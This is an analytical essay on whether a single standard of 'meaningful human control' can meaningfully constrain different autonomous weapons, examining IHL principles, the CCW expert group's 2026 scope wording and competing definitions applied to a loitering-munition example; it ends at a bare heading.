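# Whether one standard of human control can fit different autonomous weapons and still constrain them

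## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further action by a human operator. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. They don't need artificial intelligence. Naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, are a crude example and have existed for more than a century. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, also counts the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against missiles and some of the newer "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It gives its reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

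Most governments accept that humans must keep some control or judgement over autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. They have not agreed on what that control consists of. A naval mine, a ship's gun and a circling drone differ so much that a single standard for all of them has to be flexible, and critics say that flexibility leaves nothing to enforce.

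### From activation to strike

The Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists it among deployed weapons that operate without human approval of specific targets.

Long before any battle, engineers decide which radio signals will count as an enemy radar and store that pattern in the weapon as its target profile. In another weapon, the profile might be a heat shape, the sound of a type of submarine or a class of images. Government lawyers should then check that the armed forces can use the weapon lawfully. On the day, a commander picks the area and the hours based on intelligence about who and what is there, and an operator launches the munition. In the simplest version, no human does anything after the launch. The munition flies to the area and circles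 while its receiver picks up radio signals and its software compares them with the profile. When a signal matches, the munition dives on the source and explodes.

So the radar's own transmission triggers the strike. At launch the operator knew the target profile, the area and the longest possible flight time, but not which radar the munition would hit, when or where it would hit, or who would be standing nearby. Other weapons also leave some of this unknown. A gunner who shells a crossroads may not know who is crossing it, but did choose the crossroads and the moment. The ICRC therefore treats the difficulty as partly one of degree, in that autonomous weapons raise problems for the law that other weapons raise to a lesser extent or not at all.

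Some autonomous weapons have a radio link that lets a person watch the attack and call it off after launch. Soldiers, engineers and diplomats commonly classify weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, choosing and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages a target only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

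The labels are handy but describe real systems badly. UNIDIR calls the loop "somewhat ambiguous", and one reason is that an attack involves many decisions. People gather intelligence, study the surroundings, identify targets, estimate civilian harm and finally commit to the strike. The commander who sent out the radar-hunting munition is out of the loop at the last step but may have been closely involved in all the others. The labels also leave out how much time people have and how much they know. A supervisor with two seconds to veto a shot and a supervisor with ten minutes are both "on the loop". By the ICRC's account, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, so that one label covers most of them. Even a person "in the loop" adds little if they approve whatever target appears on a screen without knowing why the software proposed it, and people tend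 to go along with a machine's recommendation (automation bias).

### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Most of the argument about these weapons concerns three IHL principles.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This is difficult to apply because people and objects can change status. A soldier who surrenders or lies wounded gains protection at that moment. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The status of a tank or a military radar is more stable because it is inherently military, which lawyers call a military objective by nature.

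Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the incidental civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this comparison beforehand, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and has no fixed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. According to the ICRC, these duties may require an attacker to use a different weapon instead of an autonomous one if doing so is feasible and would let a human step in and spare civilians.

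These duties all bind people. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of them, addresses some to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the US Department of Defense's law of war manual has used similar wording since its 2023 revision, referring to persons who "plan, authorize or make other decisions". In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the chair's summary for 2020, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, listed as possible common ground that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines".

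That leaves open how much of the work a person may hand over. In 2011 a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note considered an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. The note said "this would be entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system had appropriately assessed the legal principles, though it conceded that proportionality and distinction would be especially hard for a machine. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaigning group named after the treaty provision on legal review of new weapons, objected that the note treats the law as a problem with a solution. Nobody can state where the tipping point in proportionality lies. Each case takes a moral judgement, and on this view the rules draw their force from people who could break them and choose not to. Better software does not answer that objection, but the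 objection does not rule out ever letting a machine pick out a radar, and the group did not say that it did.

The ICRC's position is narrower and easier to apply. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, they can only do so before activation, because no human acts afterwards. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins, and the ICRC puts the beginning at activation for this reason. The commander therefore has to judge every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is feasible for a radar-hunting munition active over open sea for twenty minutes, which could make few different strikes, but not for one active over a city for six hours, because nobody could even list the possible strikes. Limits on area, duration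 and type of target count as human control because they reduce the possible outcomes to a set that a person can assess in advance.

### Where states negotiate

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular arms, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). All the treaty's parties may take part in the group, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. From 2024 the GGE's task was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning that states would draft the content before deciding whether to make it legally binding.

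Consensus here means that a text passes only if no party objects, so each party in effect holds a veto. In November 2026, states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states as supporting such negotiations or open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

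Under this procedure, a phrase survives only if governments that want a ban and governments that want no new law can both accept it. The easiest way to achieve that is to choose a phrase that each side can interpret as it likes. Some agreed phrases do record real agreement, but every delegation's acceptance of a wording is weak evidence that it constrains any of them.

### How "meaningful human control" arose

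In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In a paper published the following month, Article 36 welcomed the promise, compared it with the 2011 doctrine note, and concluded that without elaboration British policy risked being "so ambiguous as to be meaningless". It therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. UNIDIR credits the group with coining the phrase.

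The paper listed three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners must know the target's surroundings, why a given object was proposed for attack, and what the weapon's effects will be. Second, a human must take a positive step to start the attack. Third, these people must be accountable for the outcome. The words "individual attacks" mattered as much as "meaningful". Article 36 accepted that one attack may cover several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks, because each attack needs its own timely assessment of the target and context. Article 36 (2015) later explained that meaningful control requires more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

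The idea spread quickly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that humans should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. At the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted it developed further. By 2016 campaigners had made it part of their definition of the weapons they wanted to ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

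UNIDIR gave several reasons for the appeal of the phrase "meaningful human control". People with no technical training can use it, and diplomats don't have to predict how robotics will develop. It fits with international humanitarian law, which already presupposes human judgement, and it leaves room for ethical concerns that purely legal or technical language pushes aside. The same paper noted that speakers had stopped specifying what humans were supposed to control. Some meant individual attacks, some the weapon system and some particular functions of it, and competing definitions multiplied as a result.

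### When a general term becomes an empty one

Vagueness alone does not make a legal term useless. UNIDIR points out that instruments of international humanitarian law rely on "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining either. A general term can cover many different cases and still exclude some, but if a term excludes nothing, a state can describe any conduct as compliant.

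Legal theorists distinguish a rule, which fixes the answer in advance (a speed limit), from a standard, which leaves the answer to judgement in each case (drive with reasonable care). Weapons law has both. The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses a rule when it exempts from its ban certain munitions that, among other conditions, contain "fewer than ten explosive submunitions". Anyone with access to the munition can count them. The proportionality principle sets a standard, because deciding whether harm is "excessive" takes judgement. Rules are easier to check, but they fit badly where the things they govern differ widely. A rule that a human must approve each shot would make a ship's gun useless when it has only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A rule loose enough to allow that gun might also allow a munition that circles over a town for hours. This is why governments turn to a standard,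 and why it matters whether the one they choose rules anything out.

Three questions help to find out. They are a yardstick for comparing formulations and come from no treaty or party to the talks.

1. Does the formulation exclude any weapon, or any use of a weapon, that someone actually wants?
2. Would two informed assessors, given the same facts, mostly agree on whether a case complies?
3. Could evidence settle a dispute between them?

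The first is about weapons that someone wants, because a ban on weapons nobody would build would not constrain its signatories. The second includes the word "mostly" because every standard has hard cases, and the whole law of war would fail if it required unanimity. The third is separate from the second because two lawyers may agree completely on a hypothetical case and still have no way to learn what an operator saw, or how long the operator had to act, in an actual case.

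The British promise of 2013 does poorly on all three. Read strictly, weapons "always under human control" permanently excludes fully autonomous weapons, which is what Article 36 took it to imply. Read loosely, it excludes nothing, because, as the group noted, nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a human setting at least some parameters of its mission. Informed readers did disagree, since the ministry's own doctrine note had left room for attacks that the campaigners believed the minister had renounced. Evidence could not have settled the matter either, because Britain did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons and kept its rules of engagement confidential, and nobody had said which facts would count. The government came some way towards this view. Article 36's *UK government* records that ahead of the 2017 talks the government called working definitions of LAWS and of "human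 control" an "essential first step".

Proportionality does better despite being vague, because it plainly forbids flattening a crowded apartment block to kill one sentry, however convenient the attack might be. Assessors agree about cases like that but disagree about less extreme ones, where legal scholars and state institutions differ even on which factors to weigh. Evidence of what the commander knew and expected can narrow the disagreement but doesn't always end it. That is about as much precision as one can fairly ask of a standard for human control.

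## Which weapons the rules cover

Even a precise standard of human control won't constrain armies if it excludes the weapons they want. Scope also affects how strict the standard can be. A standard that covers only machines nobody has built can be as strict as anyone likes, because no army will ever have to meet it.

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted by consensus a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) containing elements for a possible instrument. Paragraph 25 describes the weapons they cover. Delegates call this description a "working characterisation" because later negotiators may change it. Fitting the description does not make a weapon unlawful, since the prohibitions and the requirements on control and human judgement come in later paragraphs. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes and criticises the paragraph's opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous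 Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The table compares that sentence with the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
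| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Result | (nothing in the opening sentence) | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

### "Operating together"

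As Sari interprets the December wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon. The phrase "operating together" does not require that the weapon need the component.

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" came out of a dispute recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the morning meeting on 31 August. Russia wanted to be sure that the description covered weapons whose sensors, command post and warhead are in different places. Israel feared that "functionally integrated" would include outside sources of information that a weapon merely relies on. The United States said the phrase "really doesn't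 work for us" and proposed saying that the parts' integrated functions enable the whole system to find and attack a target. At the afternoon meeting the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, defended "operating together", saying that it meant the same as the old wording and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, doubts that it means the same. In a network, one drone's camera might spot a vehicle, software on a server might classify it, a second drone might confirm the match and a distant launcher might fire. Other devices might do these jobs in the next attack, so "the system" is whichever devices happened to cooperate, and nobody can list them beforehand. Because the description depends on capability, a sensor that merely could contribute to an attack may count as well. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to legally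 review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but says it is unclear whether the states intended it.

The chair's answer clarifies what he meant but doesn't resolve the question about Sari's network. If the two phrases are equivalent, the weather station is still excluded, but the new wording doesn't explain why. "Operating together" does make it much harder for a state to avoid the rules by splitting a weapon's functions across devices. A state could otherwise put identification on a server, selection in one drone and the warhead in another, then argue that no single device performs all three functions. A delegate at United Nations talks had raised a similar concern about an earlier phrase, "integrated combination", which might have left out weapons with physically separate parts. But the new wording creates disagreement about where a system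 ends, and therefore about whether the soldier at the launcher, the analyst at the server, or both are "operating" it.

### Capability, purpose and loss of life

"Is capable of" means about the same as "can", but several states wanted "designed to" instead. Israel argued that weapons treaties usually define weapons by their design, which reflects their intended use. China wanted the description limited to weapons designed to kill people and able to do so. Norway replied that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". It said that most weapons are designed to produce some physical effect that armies can use for different purposes, so China's wording would narrow the scope to anti-personnel weapons.

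A test of this kind has already caused trouble in the CCW. Its protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, and states have argued ever since about white phosphorus, which burns people severely but which armies buy mainly to make smoke. India mentioned the protocol's wording on 31 August and argued that "designed to" alone would be safer, but the chair was unenthusiastic.

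On 4 September, shortly before the adoption, the chair stated the group's understanding for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, that the description does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it did not contest the point. A chair's spoken statement doesn't have the force of agreed text, but a government that was present would struggle to argue later that its drone is exempt because it was designed to hit vehicles.

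The statement also makes it possible to keep the phrase about loss of life. By September 2025, states had argued for a decade over the word "lethal". *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that insisted on the word, and Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland among those that thought it unnecessary, partly because IHL does not sort weapons by lethality. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that the chair removed an earlier definition of "lethal" in December 2025. Russia and others still wanted the opening sentence to mention death. Norway objected that under such wording nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until someone had used it and counted the deaths.

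Taken literally, "in a way that results in loss of life" has that defect. Under the chair's interpretation, the weapon only has to be capable of killing. Subparagraph 25B supports this interpretation, because in the drafts it keeps a weapon within the description even when an army uses it only to destroy objects. A munition that dives on an unattended radar is therefore covered, since its warhead could kill a person standing there, but a device that can only jam or dazzle is not. The phrase excludes few weapons under the chair's interpretation and a great many if taken literally, so which weapons are covered depends heavily on a statement that is not in the paragraph.

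A single adverb could have weakened the description just as much. South Africa, hoping to add certainty, proposed that it cover weapons that "positively identify" their targets. Norway agreed with the sentiment but pointed out that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are the more worrying ones.

### What counts as human intervention

In the final phrase, "human being" replaced "human" after the United States complained that "human" is generally an adjective, so the change is smaller than it seems. The larger question is how much a person must do for a weapon to fall outside the description.

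The rules join "identify", "select" and "engage" with "and", so they cover a weapon only if it can do all three by itself. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces how this wording changed. A November 2024 draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" targets. In May 2025 the chair shortened this to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying. "Identify" came back in December because states that regarded it as a separate stage of targeting wanted it included.

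Bringing that word back was risky because delegates meant different things by it. Some meant matching an object against a stored target profile, which many weapons do, while others meant creating the profile. According to Varella, the ICRC warned that the rules would exclude many autonomous weapons if they covered only those that create their own profiles.

Under subparagraph 25A, designing or programming a set of potential targets, or their characteristics, does not by itself take a weapon outside the description. A weapon is outside it, however, when the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". This exception resembles the US policy category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

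Pakistan pointed out that the exception could defeat the purpose of the rule. It said that in practice, armed forces pick out groups of targets by their characteristics. If "tanks" is a group, then a munition that searches for tanks over a wide area for hours is exempt, although such weapons were the reason for the talks. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. The ICRC and several states preferred "group of specific targets", which would have tied the exception to individual objects. The chair kept "specific group of targets" and recorded what it meant. A specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they identified. A category within which the machine selects what to attack does not qualify, so the rules still cover the weapon.

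The distinction between a specific group of targets and a class of targets is usable. A commander who studies drone footage of six tanks parked in an orchard and sends munitions at those six has chosen a specific group. If the commander sends the same munitions to destroy any tank in the valley, the target is a class. Most informed assessors would agree about both cases, and the attack order and the footage could settle a dispute over what happened.

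The same munition can also be covered in one attack and exempt in another, because the opening sentence depends on what a weapon can do, while the exception depends on what people did before a particular attack. Nobody can tell by inspecting the weapon whether the exception will apply, so a lawyer who reviews it before purchase would be wise to assume that it is covered.

### Mines, homing missiles and lost radio links

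Sari thinks a typical mine neither "identifies" nor "selects" a target, because it merely reacts, without applying discriminating criteria or choosing between candidates. The GGE has largely treated mines as outside its remit, and a July 2024 draft expressly excluded them. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* replies that mines do fit the general description, but accepts that other treaties deal with them. That is a fair reason to leave out landmines, which have their own CCW protocol, but a weaker one for sea mines, because the protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines. A sea mine that compares engine noise with the stored sound of one type of submarine does identify its target in the sense most delegates now use. On a plain reading, paragraph 25 covers such a mine, but whether it covers a contact mine remains disputed.

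The exception exists for missiles that home on a target chosen by a human. Sari's example is an anti-radar missile fired at a particular air-defence radar, with the seeker improving the aim. If the crew instead widens the settings so that the seeker may lock on to any radar of that type within a search area, the machine selects the target from a class and the exception no longer applies.

Brazil was content to exempt today's fire-and-forget missiles because they fly only briefly, so the operator has a good idea of the conditions in which they will strike. A munition that searches for one chosen target for hours or days is different, because civilians may have gathered around the target since the launch. Brazil proposed that the exception apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported the proposal and Norway called it promising. The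 chair's statement of 4 September defined a specific group by who had determined it, without regard to how long the weapon then had to find it. Under that definition, a weapon would be exempt even if the commander knew exactly what it would hit but very little about what would be nearby.

Jamming can shift target selection from a drone's remote pilot to its software in mid-flight. Suppose a pilot marks one tank on the video feed, a jammer cuts the radio link, and the drone keeps following that tank and hits it. A person determined the specific target, so the exception applies. If the tank instead disappears behind a barn and the software searches for another matching vehicle, the drone is selecting a target within a class. Because the description is based on capability, a drone with that fallback mode arguably fits it from the day it enters service, even if its link never fails.

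Some states will resist that conclusion. Türkiye told the group that weapons need limited autonomy to complete a mission or defend themselves under jamming and cyberattack. On 4 September it stated for the record that it understands the report to permit autonomous functions within mission limits that a human has authorised beforehand. Türkiye was discussing the control requirements, not scope, but the practical difficulty is the same. After a disputed strike, investigators would need the drone's own log to establish whether it had stayed with the marked tank, and that log may have been destroyed with the drone.

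### Software that proposes targets

Some decision-support systems search video and other data and propose a target. If a person approves it, a separate gun or aircraft attacks. These systems generally fall outside paragraph 25 because a human intervenes between the proposal and the attack, and because the software cannot engage a target by itself. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also treats such tools separately, describing AI that points out notable objects to a human operator but cannot respond to them itself.

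Earlier drafts were broader. An August 2024 draft also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the chair dropped those words in November. The July 2024 draft covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", a clause Article 36 welcomed as a guard against bad-faith interpretations. That clause is absent from the December 2025 draft and from the opening sentence that states adopted in September.

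There are decent reasons for leaving decision-support software out. An autonomous weapon applies force, so the law on weapons governs it, whereas a decision-support system informs a person who then decides whether to use force. Limits on flight time or patrol area make no sense for a program on a headquarters server. A description that included everything that informs an attack would also be hard to keep from covering maps and weather forecasts, and India was already worried about the effect on civilian technology. Finally, the person who approves the target has the ordinary duty to verify it.

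The objection is that a manufacturer could exempt a weapon from the rules by adding an "approve" button for someone to click every few seconds. Press reports about Lavender, software the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people as suspected militants, have made this concern more than hypothetical. Sari calls it valid. He proposes returning to "select and engage", counting identification as part of selection, and then examining which tasks people do and which the machine does.

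The argument from weapons law justifies exempting a server from flight limits, but not dropping the requirement of genuine human judgement as soon as someone has a button to press. Restoring the clause on nominal input would have dealt with the worst cases, although assessors would then have disagreed about what "nominal" means.

The September wording offers some protection in another way. If the crew can switch off the approval step, the weapon and its software together can attack without intervention, so they fit the opening sentence even on days when a person approves every target. A state could invoke the exception and reply that whoever pressed the button determined the specific target. The chair's recorded statement does not rule out that reply. If nobody can bypass the approval step, the wording does not cover the system, however little thought the approver gives each decision.

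Sari's point about networks also applies to targeting software, which may count as one of the components "operating together" with an autonomous weapon if it feeds the weapon directly. The same program could then be part of a weapon in one brigade but only an office tool in another that doesn't connect it to a weapon.

### Narrower definitions

Some governments have preferred descriptions that exclude far more weapons. According to Sari, Britain told the GGE in 2018 that the Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun, can detect targets using parameters its controller specifies but cannot both detect and select a target through its own reasoning. If selecting a target requires such reasoning, a gun that finds, tracks and fires at a missile by itself is not an autonomous weapon, and hardly any other weapon in service would be one.

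China's 2022 working paper went further. It divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be terminated once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that expand its abilities beyond human expectations. Most commentators think a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, and no weapon known to be in service does. The Phalanx can be switched off, and the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, does not learn. A ban with this scope excludes nothing that anyone wants, because no commander would want a weapon that cannot be stopped and kills at random, and IHL already forbids its use.

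China's five characteristics define only the weapons it would prohibit. The weapons its paper calls acceptable would still be regulated. They must remain under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. Combining a narrow ban with broad regulation is coherent, but it loses its force if the narrow description becomes the scope of the whole instrument. China's proposals of August 2026 moved in that direction. Besides the design test, China asked the group to delete the sentence saying that a weapon is not exempt just because humans programmed its potential targets, arguing that the sentence might bring missiles under the rules. Without that sentence, a state could claim that writing the target profile was all the human intervention required.

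A reported attack in Ukraine shows how much the definitions differ. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in 2024 ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. On that account, the drones selected their own targets within an area people had chosen, so paragraph 25 clearly covers them. The account doesn't suggest that the drones expanded their own abilities, so they lack at least one of China's five characteristics. If nobody could recall them after launch, they also fail China's test for acceptable weapons and so fit neither of the two categories in the 2022 paper.

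## What human control is taken to mean

A weapon covered by the rules has to stay under human control, and experts have disagreed since 2014 about what that takes. Most of their definitions mention information, human action and responsibility, but applying them to the same attack shows how they differ.

Suppose a battery commander launches a loitering munition to destroy air-defence radars. It will search a 10 km by 10 km area of farmland for two hours. Its receiver reacts to the signal of one family of military radar, and the munition destroys itself if it finds none. Intelligence officers believe that several of these radars are in the area, but the radars are mounted on trucks and nobody knows where they will park. The area also contains two villages, which the staff have mapped. Engineers have tested the weapon and the crew has trained on it. It has no radio link after launch, so nobody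 can watch the strike or call it off. Paragraph 25 covers the munition because it picks its own target from a class.

### What the commander must know

The strictest conditions come from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars who want limits on military robots. In 2014 it told the CCW that a commander needs a complete picture of the place under attack and must be able to react to anything that has changed since the attack was planned. The commander must also think actively about the attack, with time to consider the target and the likely incidental harm, and must be able to abort the attack quickly. The munition fails these conditions because nobody can stop it or see what it is about to hit. Two assessors would agree on that and could prove it from the weapon's technical manual.

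In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Horowitz and Scharre (2015) object that soldiers have fought without full awareness of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and could never call back a thrown rock. If control in ICRAC's sense has hardly ever existed in war, the definition can't be used to show what autonomy changes. The objection is weaker against a rule that applies only to autonomous weapons, since someone throwing a rock at least chooses the target. But even if they applied only to autonomous weapons, ICRAC's conditions would outlaw the guns that defend ships against missiles, because their crews have no time to deliberate.

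Horowitz and Scharre worked the other way round. They began with weapons that armies already use without controversy and looked for what the users had in common. A soldier clearing a building may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 states own defensive systems that fire by themselves under human supervision. From these cases they drew three components of meaningful human control:

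- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that control over its use is effective.

The munition meets this definition. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a weapon nobody can recall may still be under control if trained operators understand how it will behave and what its limits are. A sceptic could reply that a map of the villages doesn't show where the trucks will park. The dispute would then be over what counts as "sufficient", the word Horowitz and Scharre use for the information an operator needs.

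The information must be sufficient for judging whether the attack is lawful, a judgement IHL already requires commanders to make. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* objects that conditions of this kind add nothing, because the law of armed conflict already requires the information. Horowitz and Scharre's definition does exclude some things, such as an untested weapon or a person who fires by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. But they also say that no practical definition can rule out weapons in uncontroversial use, so theirs can exclude little of what armies already do. CNAS (2015) told the CCW that these ideas help to explain how people control weapons that are not autonomous, but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

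### Where one attack ends

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, list four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention
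- accountability to a certain standard

The element about intervention is so loose that it might not exclude a munition that nobody can recall. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from another system or process instead of a human. A timer that destroys the munition after two hours might satisfy this element.

Roff and Moyes set a stricter condition for attacks, keeping Article 36's 2013 demand for a fresh human judgement before each one. A general's order to hunt radars for a month doesn't satisfy this condition, because they require the judgement to be made at the tactical level, by the people running the particular attack.

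A drone with four missiles, unlike the munition, could destroy one radar, fly 9 km and destroy another an hour later. If those were two attacks, the drone was outside human control when it began the second, but if they were one attack on two targets, it may have been under control throughout. Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined in practical terms how far apart an attack's targets may be or how long it may last. A milder version of this doubt applies to the munition. It can strike only once, but its launch could count as an attack on a radar or as permission to look for something to attack. Whether the munition is under human control is therefore undetermined, and better intelligence about the farmland wouldn't settle it.

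### Control spread across an organisation

Even an ordinary air strike can seem uncontrolled to someone who looks only at the person releasing the weapon. Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed and talked with more than 50 targeting practitioners, describes one in the ICRC blog's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post that does not state ICRC policy. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound. Other people have already found the compound, confirmed that it is a lawful target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended the bomb. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law, and gets the coordinates in a briefing pack. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so the pilot never sees the compound. The computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite.

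Because control is spread over many people at many stages, Ekelhof thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether an individual pilot has meaningful control. Ekelhof considers it better to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

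Roff and Moyes insist on judgement at the tactical level, but in the F-16 case the legal judgement came from the operational level above it. Taken literally, their rule is therefore not satisfied by a conventional strike from a crewed aircraft. The rule makes more sense if it only requires somebody to judge the particular attack, whatever that person's rank.

Assessing the munition Ekelhof's way means finding out who drew the square, who confirmed that it contained radars and who estimated the danger to the villages. In the F-16 case somebody chose the compound, whereas nobody in the organisation chose the radar that the munition will hit. But Ekelhof sets no threshold for how much distributed control is enough, so the verdict is again undetermined. According to the post, meaningful human control could still help to set that threshold.

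Roff has since taken a similar view in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, describing meaningful human control as "a set of processes and rules". Roff denies that the term ever meant physical control, which nobody has over a weapon after releasing it, and finds talk of humans in, on or around "the loop" unhelpful. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Department of Defense should replace such talk with meaningful human control. This is a notable position for a US Army lawyer because the US government has preferred the term "appropriate human judgment". Roff thinks the two terms mean the same thing.

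### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, treats control as something people can partly build in beforehand. It sorts the measures into three types. The first type limits the weapon's target types, the area and duration of its use, the size of its effects, and what it does when something goes wrong. The second acts on the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out with an exclusion zone at sea or with barriers and warnings on land. The third, human-machine interaction, lets a person supervise the weapon and step in.

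No single measure is always necessary, but the combination of measures must meet two requirements. The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. Involvement at earlier stages, such as design or testing, can't replace measures at the point of use, so engineers' work on the software can't by itself supply the human control.

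The munition has only the first type of measure. Its target profile is narrow, and a military radar is a military objective by nature, so there is little risk of it picking out a civilian object. Its area and time are also limited. But the commander can't fence off farmland that the enemy holds, and nobody supervises the weapon. Whether the limits are enough depends on how close to the villages a radar truck could park, how far the blast reaches and how much people move about in two hours. The munition passes if the trucks can't leave an empty ridge and fails if they can park beside a school. The case doesn't give enough detail to decide, but a staff officer with a map and the warhead data could get much closer to a verdict.

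Boulanin and colleagues also consider the "approve" button that might take a weapon outside paragraph 25. If a person rubber-stamps the machine's choice of target, they write, the system could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. They judge the weapon by how well the person deliberates, which makes evasion harder but requires evidence of what the person was thinking.

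### Reasons and responsibility

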